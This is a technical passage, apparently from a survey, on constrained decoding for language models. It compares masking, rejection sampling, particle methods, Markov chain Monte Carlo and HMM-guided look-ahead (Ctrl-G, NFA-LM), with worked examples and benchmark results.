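α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, (d / r)^γ),

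where the developer chooses α_min and γ. A helpful token's log-probability moves a fraction α of the way towards that of the most probable token. Take α_min = 0.25 and γ = 1, and suppose that the best token has a log-probability of −1 and "cat" has −8. With a distance of 5 and 20 tokens left, α is 0.44 and the score of "cat" rises to −4.9. With 5 tokens left, α is 1 and "cat" draws level with the best token. Tokens that begin a required word get nearly the same boost. At the end, the program ranks the surviving texts by the model's original probabilities.

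Collura and colleagues prove that the output obeys the rule if the starting distance is no greater than the token budget. As with any decoder that looks ahead, the distance never exceeds the number of tokens left, so it is zero when generation ends.

This argument holds only if every surviving text has at least one permitted continuation, and TRIDENT's pseudocode does not always leave one when an event takes several tokens. Suppose "cat" is already in the text and exactly four tokens are left, enough for "politician" and the end token. After the first token of "politician", the word is still incomplete, so the recorded distance remains 4 while only three tokens are left. The pseudocode therefore discards this continuation, along with all others. A token-level automaton like that of Koo and colleagues avoids the problem because it has separate states for half-written words, so the distance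 can fall with every token. The problem is probably rare in practice, since the pressure tends to make the required words appear early.

Collura and colleagues tested the method on Ordered CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence that contains several everyday words in a given order. They ran TRIDENT with 64 beams on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with OpenAI models that had only the instruction in the prompt:

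| System | Sentences that satisfy the rule | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 42.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 42.7 | 25.2 |
| o1 | 99.8% | 43.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 8B with TRIDENT | 100% | 40.0 | 25.6 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure how much a sentence overlaps with sentences that people wrote for the same words. TRIDENT has the best score on one and the worst on the other. The comparison does not include Llama without TRIDENT, so it does not show whether enforcement made the sentences better or worse. The OpenAI models all date from 2024 or earlier, yet o1, the only one trained to reason before answering, broke the rule in just 0.2% of cases. On a task this simple, then, the main advantage of enforcement over a strong model is the guarantee.

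Enforcement can also correct a model's mistakes if the rule is known to hold. In another test, a classifier labelled sequences of clothing pictures that followed rules about what people can wear together and in which order. On its own, the classifier labelled 64.1% of the sequences without error, and with TRIDENT it labelled up to 80.7% without error.

### How hard it is to find the best valid output

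Beam search can miss the most probable valid output. Collura and colleagues justify using an approximation with a theorem that finding this output is NP-hard even for a Markov chain, in which each state's probability depends only on the previous state, and a rule that only fixes the state at one particular step. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. They argue from the theorem that replacing the language model with a simpler Markov model, as a competing method does, would not make the search tractable in general.

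The theorem conflicts with a standard method, dynamic programming, which solves this problem quickly. Let best_k(j) be the probability of the most likely path that is in state j at step k. Then

best_{k+1}(j) = max over i of best_k(i) · P(j | i).

A program computes these values step by step, looks up the required state at the required step, and then traces the path back. For a chain with 1,000 states and 32 steps, this takes about 31 million multiplications.

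The mistake comes from the starting point of the proof in the appendix. The proof translates a shortest-path problem into the Markov chain problem. In the shortest-path problem, every connection has a cost and a length, and the task is to find the path with the lowest total cost whose total length stays within a limit. This is NP-hard in general, but the proof uses the special case in which all lengths are equal. The limit then only restricts the number of connections, and dynamic programming finds the lowest-cost path. For the hardness of this case, the proof cites *Constrained Shortest Path and Hierarchical Structures* (Erzin, Plotnikov and Ladygin, 2022), which states it without proof and refers to older literature. *Algorithms for the Weight Constrained Shortest Path Problem* (Dumitrescu and Boland, 2002), which calls lengths "weights", correctly excludes this case by describing the problem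 on graphs without cycles as NP-hard "unless all weights are equal or all costs are equal".

Dynamic programming also works with a temporal rule if the program stores one value for each combination of Markov state and automaton state. In the running example with independent events, the most probable trace of three events that obeys both rules is *auth, auth, auth*, with probability 0.027, followed by *auth, read, log* with 0.024. The clothing classifier classifies each picture separately, so an exact search would work there too. A language model is harder to search because texts that reach the same automaton state can still lead to different next-token probabilities. This difficulty is a good reason to use beam search, independent of the theorem.

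### Models that fill in many positions at once

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and predicts a token for every position at once, rather than writing from left to right. It then keeps some of these predictions, turns the others back into blanks and repeats the process until no blanks remain.

The model chooses the tokens within each round independently, so checking each position separately is not enough. For example, if the output has to be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" may both be valid. A full stop is then possible in either position, but choosing it in both gives "..", which is not a number.

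Dang and Ermon (2026) use the independence in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*. Within a round, the model's prediction is a simple distribution over complete outputs, so an unrolled automaton makes conditioning on a rule tractable. Their backward calculation has the same form as the one for the budget-aware mask, but it adds up probabilities instead of recording only whether a valid ending exists. The decoder then draws a complete valid output and keeps some of its tokens. That output is a valid completion of the kept tokens, so the next round cannot reach a dead end.

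With a DFA, each round samples exactly from the model's prediction conditioned on the rule. With an NFA, the outputs are still valid, but the method gives too much weight to outputs with several accepting paths. Even with a DFA, the final outputs do not follow the conditional distribution of the whole multi-round process, a distribution Dang and Ermon describe as intractable.

Processing the positions one after another added 114% to the running time, so Dang and Ermon repeatedly split the sequence in half instead. Once the automaton's state at the midpoint is fixed, the two halves are independent and a graphics processor can sample them in parallel. This requires more arithmetic but fewer consecutive steps, and it reduced the added time to 4%.

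The table shows results for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, when it always picks the most probable tokens. With the rule enforced, all outputs are valid.

| Task | Valid without the rule | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls, Python format | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
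| Countdown (reach a number by arithmetic) | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Maths word problems | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

How much the rule helps depends on how much of the task it covers. In Countdown, the automaton requires correct arithmetic and the right final number, which guarantees a perfect score. In Sudoku, it enforces only the layout and the given digits, but that was enough for the model to solve most puzzles. For database queries, the rule covers grammar and the names of tables and columns. This made every query valid but barely increased the number that returned the right result.

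The effect is larger when the model samples at random. Enforcing the rule raised the share of Dream's JSON function calls that were correct from 22.3% to 69.0%. Without the rule, only 31.2% were valid. Part of the gain comes from the order in which the model fills in the blanks. Dang and Ermon compute how confident the model is in each token given the rule, and keep the most certain tokens first. On another set of Python-style function calls, enforcing the rule with the model's original confidence scores raised accuracy from 56.1% to 68.4%, and recomputing the scores raised it to 76.4%.

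The method does not cover context-free grammars, so it cannot ensure that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. Other researchers handle such grammars in diffusion models by proposing tokens and rejecting those that leave no valid completion. Dang and Ermon point out that this is not guaranteed to succeed within a limited number of attempts, because the decoder may reject nearly every proposal.

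## How masking distorts the model's distribution

A budget-aware mask makes every output valid, but it generally does not sample from the target distribution p(x | rule). That distribution gives each valid output x the probability p(x) / Z, where Z = p(rule).

### The size of the distortion

At step t, the mask blocks some events and leaves others with a total probability of Z_t. Softmax then divides the probability of each permitted event by Z_t. Over a whole run, a valid output x therefore appears with probability

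p_mask(x) = p(x) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n).

The values Z_t depend on the path the output takes, so masking divides the probabilities of different outputs by different amounts. Under masking, the probability of x is its target probability multiplied by Z / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n). An output appears too often if this factor is above 1 and too rarely if it is below 1.

In the running example with three independent events, Z is 0.24. On the trace *auth, read, log*, the mask first blocks only *read*, which leaves 0.6. It blocks nothing at the second step, which leaves 1, and everything except *log* at the third, which leaves 0.2. The product is 0.12, so masking produces this trace with probability 0.024 / 0.12 = 0.20, while the target is 0.10. The other valid traces fall into two groups:

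| Traces | Model alone | Product of the Z_t | Masked | Target | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *auth, read, log* | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| *auth* first, no *read* | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| *log* or *other* first, no *read* | 0.108 | 0.216 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.11 |

With the mask, the agent reads the record twice as often as it would under conditioning. After *auth, read*, the model without the mask would write the *log* in only one case out of five. Conditioning discards the other four cases as violations, while the mask forces a *log* in all five.

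Masking causes no distortion if the product is the same for every valid output, as it is when the mask never blocks anything. Iturbide and colleagues prove that blocking tokens that lead straight into a dead end changes the probabilities of the possible outputs but not which outputs are possible.

The distortion can be much larger than in the previous example. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammar that accepts 00000 and all five-digit binary strings that start with 1, 17 strings in total. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers a model that gives all binary strings of this length the same probability. The string 00000 should then appear once in 17 outputs, but under the mask it appears in half of them, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros. Park and colleagues also tested the grammar on Mixtral-8x7B, with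 a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. The model produced such a string about 90% of the time without the mask, but only 30% of the time with it.

### Sampling until the rule holds

Rejection sampling doesn't distort the distribution, but it needs 1/Z attempts on average. In the running example, that is about four attempts, with a 6% chance that ten in a row fail. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the average number of attempts is exponential in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the conditional distribution and the model's own. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it equals −ln Z, which is also the semantic loss.

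Sampling repeatedly until an output follows the rules is impractical when the rules are strict. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 500 test scripts for the database engine SQLite, and only 2 followed the required grammar. At that rate, one valid script takes about 250 attempts on average.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by recording invalid beginnings and never drawing them again. In the running example, ruling out every trace that starts with *read* removes 0.4 of the probability, all of it on invalid traces. The acceptance rate rises from 0.24 to 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, so a valid trace takes 2.5 attempts on average. The method remains exact because it removes only invalid outputs and rescales everything else by the same factor.

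### Weighting each token by its chance of success

Sampling from the target token by token would require a correction at every step. Let c be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a given partial output, ends up obeying the rule. The exact probability of the next token v is then proportional to

p(v | text so far) · c(text so far, v).

Park and colleagues call c the "expected future grammaticality". A mask replaces c with 1 whenever c is above zero. In the running example, after *auth*, c is 0.2 if the next event is *read* and 0.6 if it is anything else. The mask therefore leaves the probability of *read* at 0.4, while the exact probability is 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.18.

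For a language model, c is intractable, so Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, initially sets c to 1 for every valid beginning, as masking does. After each sample, it works backwards along the text and lowers the estimates by the probability the model gave to blocked tokens.

Suppose the first sample in the running example is *auth, read, log*. ASAp's estimate of c is then correct after *auth, read*, at 0.2, but is still 1 after *auth, auth*, where the true value is 0.6. The probability of drawing the same sequence again falls from 0.20 to 0.05, below the target of 0.10. Further samples correct the remaining estimates.

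Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows. The proof doesn't establish how many samples a given accuracy requires, and the distribution can get worse before the estimates converge. On the SQLite scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target distribution than samples from plain masking.

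### Correcting the mask with weighted particles

The masses Z_t are a by-product of masking, so a program can use them to undo the distortion. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, run several partial outputs, or particles, side by side. Each starts with weight 1, and the program repeats three steps:

1. Extend every unfinished particle by one token under the mask.
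2. Multiply the particle's weight by Z_t.
3. If the weights have become very unequal, draw a new set of particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and make all weights equal again.

Without the third step, the method is called importance sampling. Each finished particle then has the weight Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n, which cancels the divisor in p_mask. Suppose ten particles from the running example match the masked distribution exactly, with two, three and five traces from the three rows of the table. The total weights for the rows are 2 × 0.12 = 0.24, 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 and 5 × 0.216 = 1.08. These are 10%, 45% and 45% of the sum, as in the target distribution.

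The third step saves computation by dropping particles early when the model puts little probability on any allowed continuation. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a model that may not use words of more than five letters and has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Almost all of the model's probability is on finishing the word "mortgage", so Z_t is close to zero and the particle will probably be dropped. But a particle's weight falls only once its likely continuations are forbidden. In the running example, a particle with *auth, read* has the same weight as one with *auth, auth* until the example's third step.

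Some rules take too long to check against 100,000 tokens at every step, for instance when each check runs a program. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw tokens one at a time, removing each invalid one, until they find a valid token. They then continue until they find a second, which they use only to estimate Z_t. If ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid token, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds, the estimate is (1 − ψ) / (n + 1). In q0, where the true value is 0.6, the estimate is 0.3, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36. Its average is exactly 0.6, and the particle method still converges to the target when the estimates are correct on average.

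The correction improved accuracy in several experiments. Loula and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write database queries, using ten particles. It answered 53.1% of the questions correctly without constraints, 55.9% with a grammar mask, and 59.7% with the mask and the weights. The weights made no significant difference in a task that involved inferring an agent's goal. In the query experiment of Dang and colleagues, accuracy with the budget-aware mask rose from 59.0% with one particle, which allows no correction, to 69.0% with eight.

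The weighted sample converges to the target as the number of particles grows. But for importance sampling, Loula and colleagues note that the number needed for a good approximation is exponential in the KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution. This divergence is only 0.066 in the running example, so a few particles are enough. A run of 100 independent episodes of this kind would have a divergence of 6.6 and need about 700 particles, and a run of 300 would need nearly 400 million. Resampling avoids much of this growth because it corrects each episode before the next begins.

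### Moving from one valid output to another

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves a single output step by step. Their method first generates a valid output under the mask. At each step, it keeps the current output up to a randomly chosen point, generates a new ending under the mask, and randomly accepts the new version or keeps the old one.

In the simplest version, the program generates each new output from scratch. Let W be the product of the Z_t for an output. The program accepts a new output with probability min(1, W(new) / W(old)), and the unknown Z cancels out of this ratio. In the running example, the probability of *auth, read, log* falls from 0.20 to 0.116 after one step and 0.104 after two.

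The paper proves that every output is valid and that the distance to the target shrinks towards zero, but it shows only by experiment that this happens quickly. For the version that starts from scratch, a standard argument gives a convergence rate. Whatever the current output is, each step has a probability of at least Z of being equivalent to an exact draw from the target. After k steps, the error in any probability is therefore at most (1 − Z)^k. This is also the probability that k attempts at rejection sampling all fail, so the general guarantee is no better than for rejection sampling. The practical advantages are that the program has a valid output whenever it stops and often converges much faster than the bound.

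Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the SQLite scripts for fuzzing, running software on varied inputs to find bugs. After an hour, fuzzing with scripts from plain masking had tested 28.3% of the program's branches, compared with 29.9% for ASAp and 33.7% for the best Markov chain. But of the three versions of the chain, the one furthest from the target distribution reached slightly more branches than the others, so variety may matter more for finding bugs than matching the model's probabilities.

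### Conditioning a local approximation

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) reuses the local distribution behind the pseudo-semantic loss. The method builds this distribution around an output of the unmasked model, conditions it on the rule with a circuit, and draws a valid output close to the original. It repeats this several times, weights the valid outputs to correct for the approximation, and draws one according to the weights. The result always obeys the rule, but it follows p(x | rule) only in the limit of many samples.

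One test measured how banning a list of offensive words changed the toxicity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's continuations. On prompts that were already toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation was 38.3% without the ban, 32.4% when a mask enforced it and 28.0% when the model was conditioned on it. A mask can let the model write a sentence that leads up to an insult and then change only the last word, while conditioning also makes such sentences less likely.

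They also report that the same Llama model solved every Sudoku puzzle with ten empty cells, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9%. The perfect score is due more to the circuit than to the model, because the rule contained all of Sudoku's constraints and any output that satisfied it was a solution.

### Why no method is both fast and exact

Rejection sampling draws from the exact distribution, but there is no bound on how long it takes to return an output. If their mask is budget-aware, the particle method and the Markov chain return a valid output after a fixed amount of computation, but their distribution only approaches the exact one as computation increases.

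Unless P = NP, no method can be both fast and guaranteed to have a small error for every model and rule. In the network constructed earlier, the final bit indicates, almost without error, whether the first 50 random bits satisfy some formula. Suppose the rule requires the final bit to be 1. If the formula has a solution and the network's errors are rare enough, nearly all of p(x | rule) falls on solutions of the formula. A fast sampler that was always close to this distribution would therefore find solutions to arbitrary formulas, which is NP-hard. Masking avoids this difficulty because it generates 50 random bits and then forces the final bit to be 1, whether or not they satisfy the formula.

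A developer may also give up the goal of matching the original model's conditional distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model while the mask is active, rewarding good complete outputs and penalizing the model for moving too far from the original. The model can then learn to avoid beginnings that the mask would force into a poor ending. The resulting distribution depends on the reward and differs from the original model's conditional distribution.

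### Do constraints harm reasoning?

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dispute that began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) reported that models lost accuracy when they had to reason inside a JSON schema. Dottxt, the company that develops Outlines, replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained models was unfair. *CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) then proved that a grammar with finitely many outputs and no room for reasoning reduces what a model can express.

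Nguyen and colleagues use the formula above to argue that masking never makes a valid output less likely, because it divides the output's original probability by the product of the Z_t, which is at most 1. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the format, masking the answer therefore cannot lower the correct answer's probability. It may still give the correct answer less probability than conditioning would.

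This does not necessarily conflict with the Mixtral result, where masking cut the share of strings ending in 1 from 90% to 30%, because the 90% includes strings of any length, most of which the grammar rejects. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer in the wrong format as wrong, so an evaluator who accepts such answers could still find that a mask lowers accuracy.

In one of their experiments, small open models had to join the last letters of four names. The models either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned freely first and then had a second model extract the answer from the text. The last two columns use the same reasoning:

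| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, masked | Free reasoning, answer unmasked | Free reasoning, answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1% | 62.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Masking the answer raised accuracy for every model, partly because the mask required exactly four letters, which gave the models information about the answer. Reasoning inside JSON was worse than free reasoning for four of the six models. Results for JSON reasoning also varied widely with the prompt's wording, and the standard deviation for Qwen3.5-9B was 27 percentage points. This supports the view of Nguyen and colleagues that the prompt and the output format cause most of the loss.

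The argument does not cover masks that restrict the reasoning itself, because these can exclude the steps that lead to the correct answer. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) forced a model to review its own answers in a fixed structure, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. The mask turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into correct ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models with fewer than three billion parameters are especially at risk, because they may need to write out intermediate steps that don't fit in a rigid schema.

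*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a mask helped Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B when the permitted language matched the code the task required. Rules A and B restrict only tool calls, so an agent can still reason freely between calls. The main risk is that the mask will distort its choices, for example by making it read twice as many records as it should.

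## Conditioning on the rule with a tractable companion model

Sampling from p(x | rule) token by token requires c, the chance that the model will still end up obeying the rule, which is intractable for a language model. One way around this is a companion model, a much simpler model of the same kind of text, for which a program can compute c exactly. The decoder then draws token v with a probability proportional to

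p(v | text so far) · c_HMM(text so far, v),

where p comes from the language model and c_HMM from the companion, usually a hidden Markov model (HMM).

### How the look-ahead works

An HMM generates text from a hidden state, which takes one of h values and can change with every token. Three tables of probabilities define the model. They cover the first hidden state, the next hidden state given the current one, and the token given the hidden state. The probability of a text x together with its hidden states z is

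P(x, z) = P(z_1) · P(x_1 | z_1) · P(z_2 | z_1) · P(x_2 | z_2) · … · P(z_n | z_{n−1}) · P(x_n | z_n).

Under this model, later tokens depend on earlier ones only through the hidden state. A program can therefore merge all histories that end in the same hidden state and the same automaton state, which it cannot do for a language model. Let β_t(z, s) be the probability that a run in hidden state z and automaton state s after t tokens will be in an accepting state after n tokens. Then:

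- β_n(z, s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise;
- β_t(z, s) = Σ_{z′} P(z′ | z) · Σ_v P(v | z′) · β_{t+1}(z′, s′), where s′ is the state that token v leads to from s.

This is the backward calculation of the budget-aware mask, with probabilities in place of zeros and ones. The program runs it once, before generation. As the language model generates text, the program updates the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. c_HMM is the average of β_t(z, s) weighted by these probabilities.

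*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced this recursion for arbitrary DFAs and showed that sampling a text takes time proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of edges in the DFA. For 100 tokens, 20 edges and 4,096 hidden states, that is about 34 billion steps, which a graphics processor can handle easily. Doubling the number of hidden states quadruples the work.

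In the running example the events are independent, so an HMM with a single hidden state describes them perfectly. The look-ahead values then depend only on the automaton state and the number of events left:

| Events left | q0 (not authenticated) | q1 (nothing due) | q2 (*log* due) | q3 (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0 |
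| 3 | 0.24 | 0.376 | 0.312 | 0 |

The run starts in q0 with three events left. An *auth* leads to q1 with two events left, so its weight is 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.132. The weights of *log* and *other* are 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 and 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, and a *read* has weight 0. Dividing by their sum, 0.24, gives *auth* a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.50 under the mask. After *auth*, a *read* has its exact probability of 0.18, and the *log* is then certain. The trace *auth, read, log* therefore has probability 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.10, which is exactly the target, while masking gives it 0.20.

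The companion only approximates a real language model. Suppose the agent has two events left, chooses *read* or *other* with equal probability, and writes the *log* after a *read* only one time in ten. The target is for the agent to read the record in 9% of runs, and masking gives 50%. If the companion puts the probability of a *log* after a *read* at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the agent reads in 23% of runs. If the companion puts it at 0.01, the agent reads in only 1%. The automaton guarantees that every run obeys the rule in all these cases, because c_HMM is zero whenever no valid ending exists. The HMM affects only how often each valid output appears.

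The same look-ahead can steer a model towards properties that have no automaton. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the rule with a small classifier that multiplies per-token weights to score, for example, how likely a text is to be non-toxic. Decoding takes only about 10% longer, but toxic outputs remain possible.

### From keywords to arbitrary automata

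Zhang, Dang and colleagues developed this method, called GeLaTo, in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023). They sampled texts from GPT2-large and trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states to maximize the probability of those texts. This training, called distillation, does not involve the rule, so the same HMM can be used with any number of rules.

GeLaTo handled only one kind of rule, that certain keywords must appear. Its running time doubles with every additional keyword. On CommonGen, which requires three to five words in any order and any inflected form, all of GeLaTo's sentences contained the required words. Their BLEU-4 score was 29.0, slightly above the 28.6 of the best earlier search method. GeLaTo took 14 to 39 seconds per sentence with a narrow beam search, while the earlier method took around eight to ten minutes.

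The formula needs a change if the language model already has the keywords in its prompt and has learned to use them. Such a model is much more likely to succeed than an HMM trained on ordinary sentences would predict, so multiplying by the HMM's estimate overcorrects. For this case, Zhang and colleagues took a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, with a weight they tuned on training data. An agent's developer would face the same question, since the prompt usually includes the rules.

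Ctrl-G, the 2024 system, extended the look-ahead to every rule with a DFA and used an HMM with 32,768 hidden states. On CommonGen it again satisfied every rule and raised the BLEU-4 score to 31.5. Zhang and colleagues then applied it to TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for which they trained an HMM of about 2 billion parameters on 5 million sampled texts. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in one, often with required phrases, a required number of words, or both. Human raters, who did not know the rules, scored the quality from 1 to 5. The last column counts texts that followed the rules and scored above 3:

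| Task | System | Quality | Follows the rules | Follows them and reads well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | TULU2-7B, prompt only | 3.83 | 23% | 21% |
| Continue | GPT-4, prompt only | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continue | TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Fill a gap | TULU2-7B, prompt only | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| Fill a gap | GPT-4, prompt only | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Fill a gap | TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

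In the gap-filling task, the language model received only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the rule, so only the HMM could steer the story towards it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably follow such simple rules more often. The comparison with the unguided TULU2-7B is more informative, because enforcement improved the writing as well as making it valid.

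A smaller experiment shows that following a rule does not guarantee a correct answer. TULU2-7B's reasoning had left out some of the numbers given in 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues used Ctrl-G to encourage the model to use all the numbers, and its accuracy on these problems rose from 24.9% to 28.3%.

### Rules whose DFA is too large

Ctrl-G needs a DFA, which can be exponentially larger than an equivalent NFA. Sun and Meel's decoder, NFA-LM, uses the NFA directly and estimates c_HMM by random sampling. It uses the approximate counting method for NFAs, but weights each text by its probability under the HMM.

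The program first builds a stock of valid endings. It starts at the last token and works backwards, and at each step it does the following for every pair of NFA state and hidden state:

1. It takes the sampled endings stored for all the pairs that one more token can lead to, and puts that token in front of each.
2. It discards some of them at random, so that the chance of an ending being in the sample is proportional to its probability under the HMM.
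3. If an ending can arrive through several NFA states, it keeps only the copy from the first of these states in a fixed order.
4. It counts the remaining endings and divides by the sampling rate, which gives an estimate of the total probability of all valid endings.
5. It discards more endings at random, until each sample holds about one on average, and stores the rest for the next step back.

The third step prevents the double counting that NFAs otherwise cause. To keep the random error small, the program runs these steps on many samples at once, averages the estimates in groups, and takes the median of the averages. It then repeats the procedure several times and takes the median of the results.

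Once the language model starts writing, the text so far may have led the NFA to several states. For each candidate token, the program pools the stored endings of those states, removes duplicates in the same way, and estimates c_HMM. Ignoring the vocabulary size and some logarithmic factors, the total running time grows as n² · m³ · h² / ε², where m is now the number of NFA states and ε is the tolerated relative error.

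Sun and Meel tested the decoder on the same 500 tasks as Ctrl-G. Each task combines CommonGen keywords with a regular expression, such as "some keyword appears on both sides of the word *and*", and allows up to 64 tokens. The decoder guided two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, each with an HMM of only 128 hidden states. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, graded the valid outputs for fluency and coherence on a scale from 1 to 4, and was also one of the models tested.

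| Method | Model | Valid outputs | Average time | Quality of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Rule in the prompt only | Qwen3.5-2B | 38.0% | 1.0 s | 1.89 |
| Rule in the prompt only | Gemma-4-E2B | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (mask) | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 2.8 s | 1.75 |
| XGrammar (mask) | Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
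| Ctrl-G | Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 152.6 s | 2.58 |
| Ctrl-G | Gemma-4-E2B | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 27.7 s | 2.44 |
| NFA-LM | Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Only XGrammar and NFA-LM satisfied every rule, and one example shows why their quality differs. The keywords included "actress", "iron", "curl" and "uses", and a keyword had to appear on both sides of "and". With XGrammar, the model wrote a good sentence about an actress curling her hair, which did not yet satisfy the rule. It then repeated the word "end" dozens of times before closing with "and uses". The mask did not intervene until the budget had almost run out, because the rule could still be satisfied. With NFA-LM, the sentence continued "for her role and uses the style in the film". The XGrammar output scored 1.5 and the NFA-LM output scored 3.0.

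The test probably exaggerates XGrammar's weakness, because the prompts for the constrained methods listed the keywords but not the rule. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the output still needed an "and". Stating the rule in the prompt as well as masking might produce much less filler.

Ctrl-G's outputs scored higher than NFA-LM's. Sun and Meel attribute this to Ctrl-G's exact calculation of c_HMM, but the tasks that Ctrl-G finished in time mostly had smaller automata and may have been easier to write good text for. The table also leaves out the natural alternative of sampling repeatedly from the unguided Gemma model and keeping the first valid output. Gemma could make about 28 attempts in the 28 seconds that NFA-LM takes. This method would fail on the hardest rules, but nobody has measured how many rules that is.

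### Formats with nested brackets

Neither Ctrl-G nor NFA-LM covers formats with brackets nested to any depth, because tracking the nesting requires a stack. An approximation scheme for general context-free grammars exists, but Sun and Meel note that its running time grows like n^57, where n is the length of the text. At 64 tokens, that factor alone is about 10^103.

Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid this by requiring a deterministic push-down automaton, which has at most one possible move at any point. They count an output as valid if the stack is empty at the end. To empty the stack, the automaton must first remove the top item and anything it has since put on top of it, and then remove everything below. For each possible length u of the first step, the method multiplies the probability of finishing that step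 in u tokens by the probability of clearing the rest in the remaining tokens, and sums the products. It can store the values for single stack items and combine them for any stack, so the calculation is exact and takes polynomial time. Ctrl-G would need a separate state for every possible stack, and its time and memory grew exponentially in a test with balanced brackets.

Scribner and colleagues have so far checked the method only on HMMs with two hidden states and texts of up to ten symbols, where it matched a brute-force count exactly. To use it with a language model, they still have to handle tokens that do not line up with the grammar's symbols.

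### How large the error is

Sampling error in NFA-LM cannot cause a violation. At the last token, the program checks whether each candidate completes a valid text, instead of estimating, and gives it weight 1 or 0. Earlier, a positive estimate means that the program has found at least one valid ending. Sampling can miss valid endings, so a token that could lead to a valid text may get weight zero. If every token gets weight zero, the decoder has no token to choose, and the proof of validity explicitly excludes this case.

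The effect on the distribution is harder to bound. Sun and Meel prove that, along any given text, all the estimates of c_HMM are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the exact values with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a related argument to derive a limit of n · ε on the total variation distance between NFA-LM's outputs and those of a decoder with exact HMM look-ahead. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, so it cannot exceed 1. The tests used ε = 0.1 and up to 64 tokens, which makes the limit 6.4 at the maximum length. At this ε, the limit is uninformative for any text of ten tokens or more. Lowering it to 0.1 for 64 tokens would require an ε of about 0.0016 and roughly 4,000 times as many samples.

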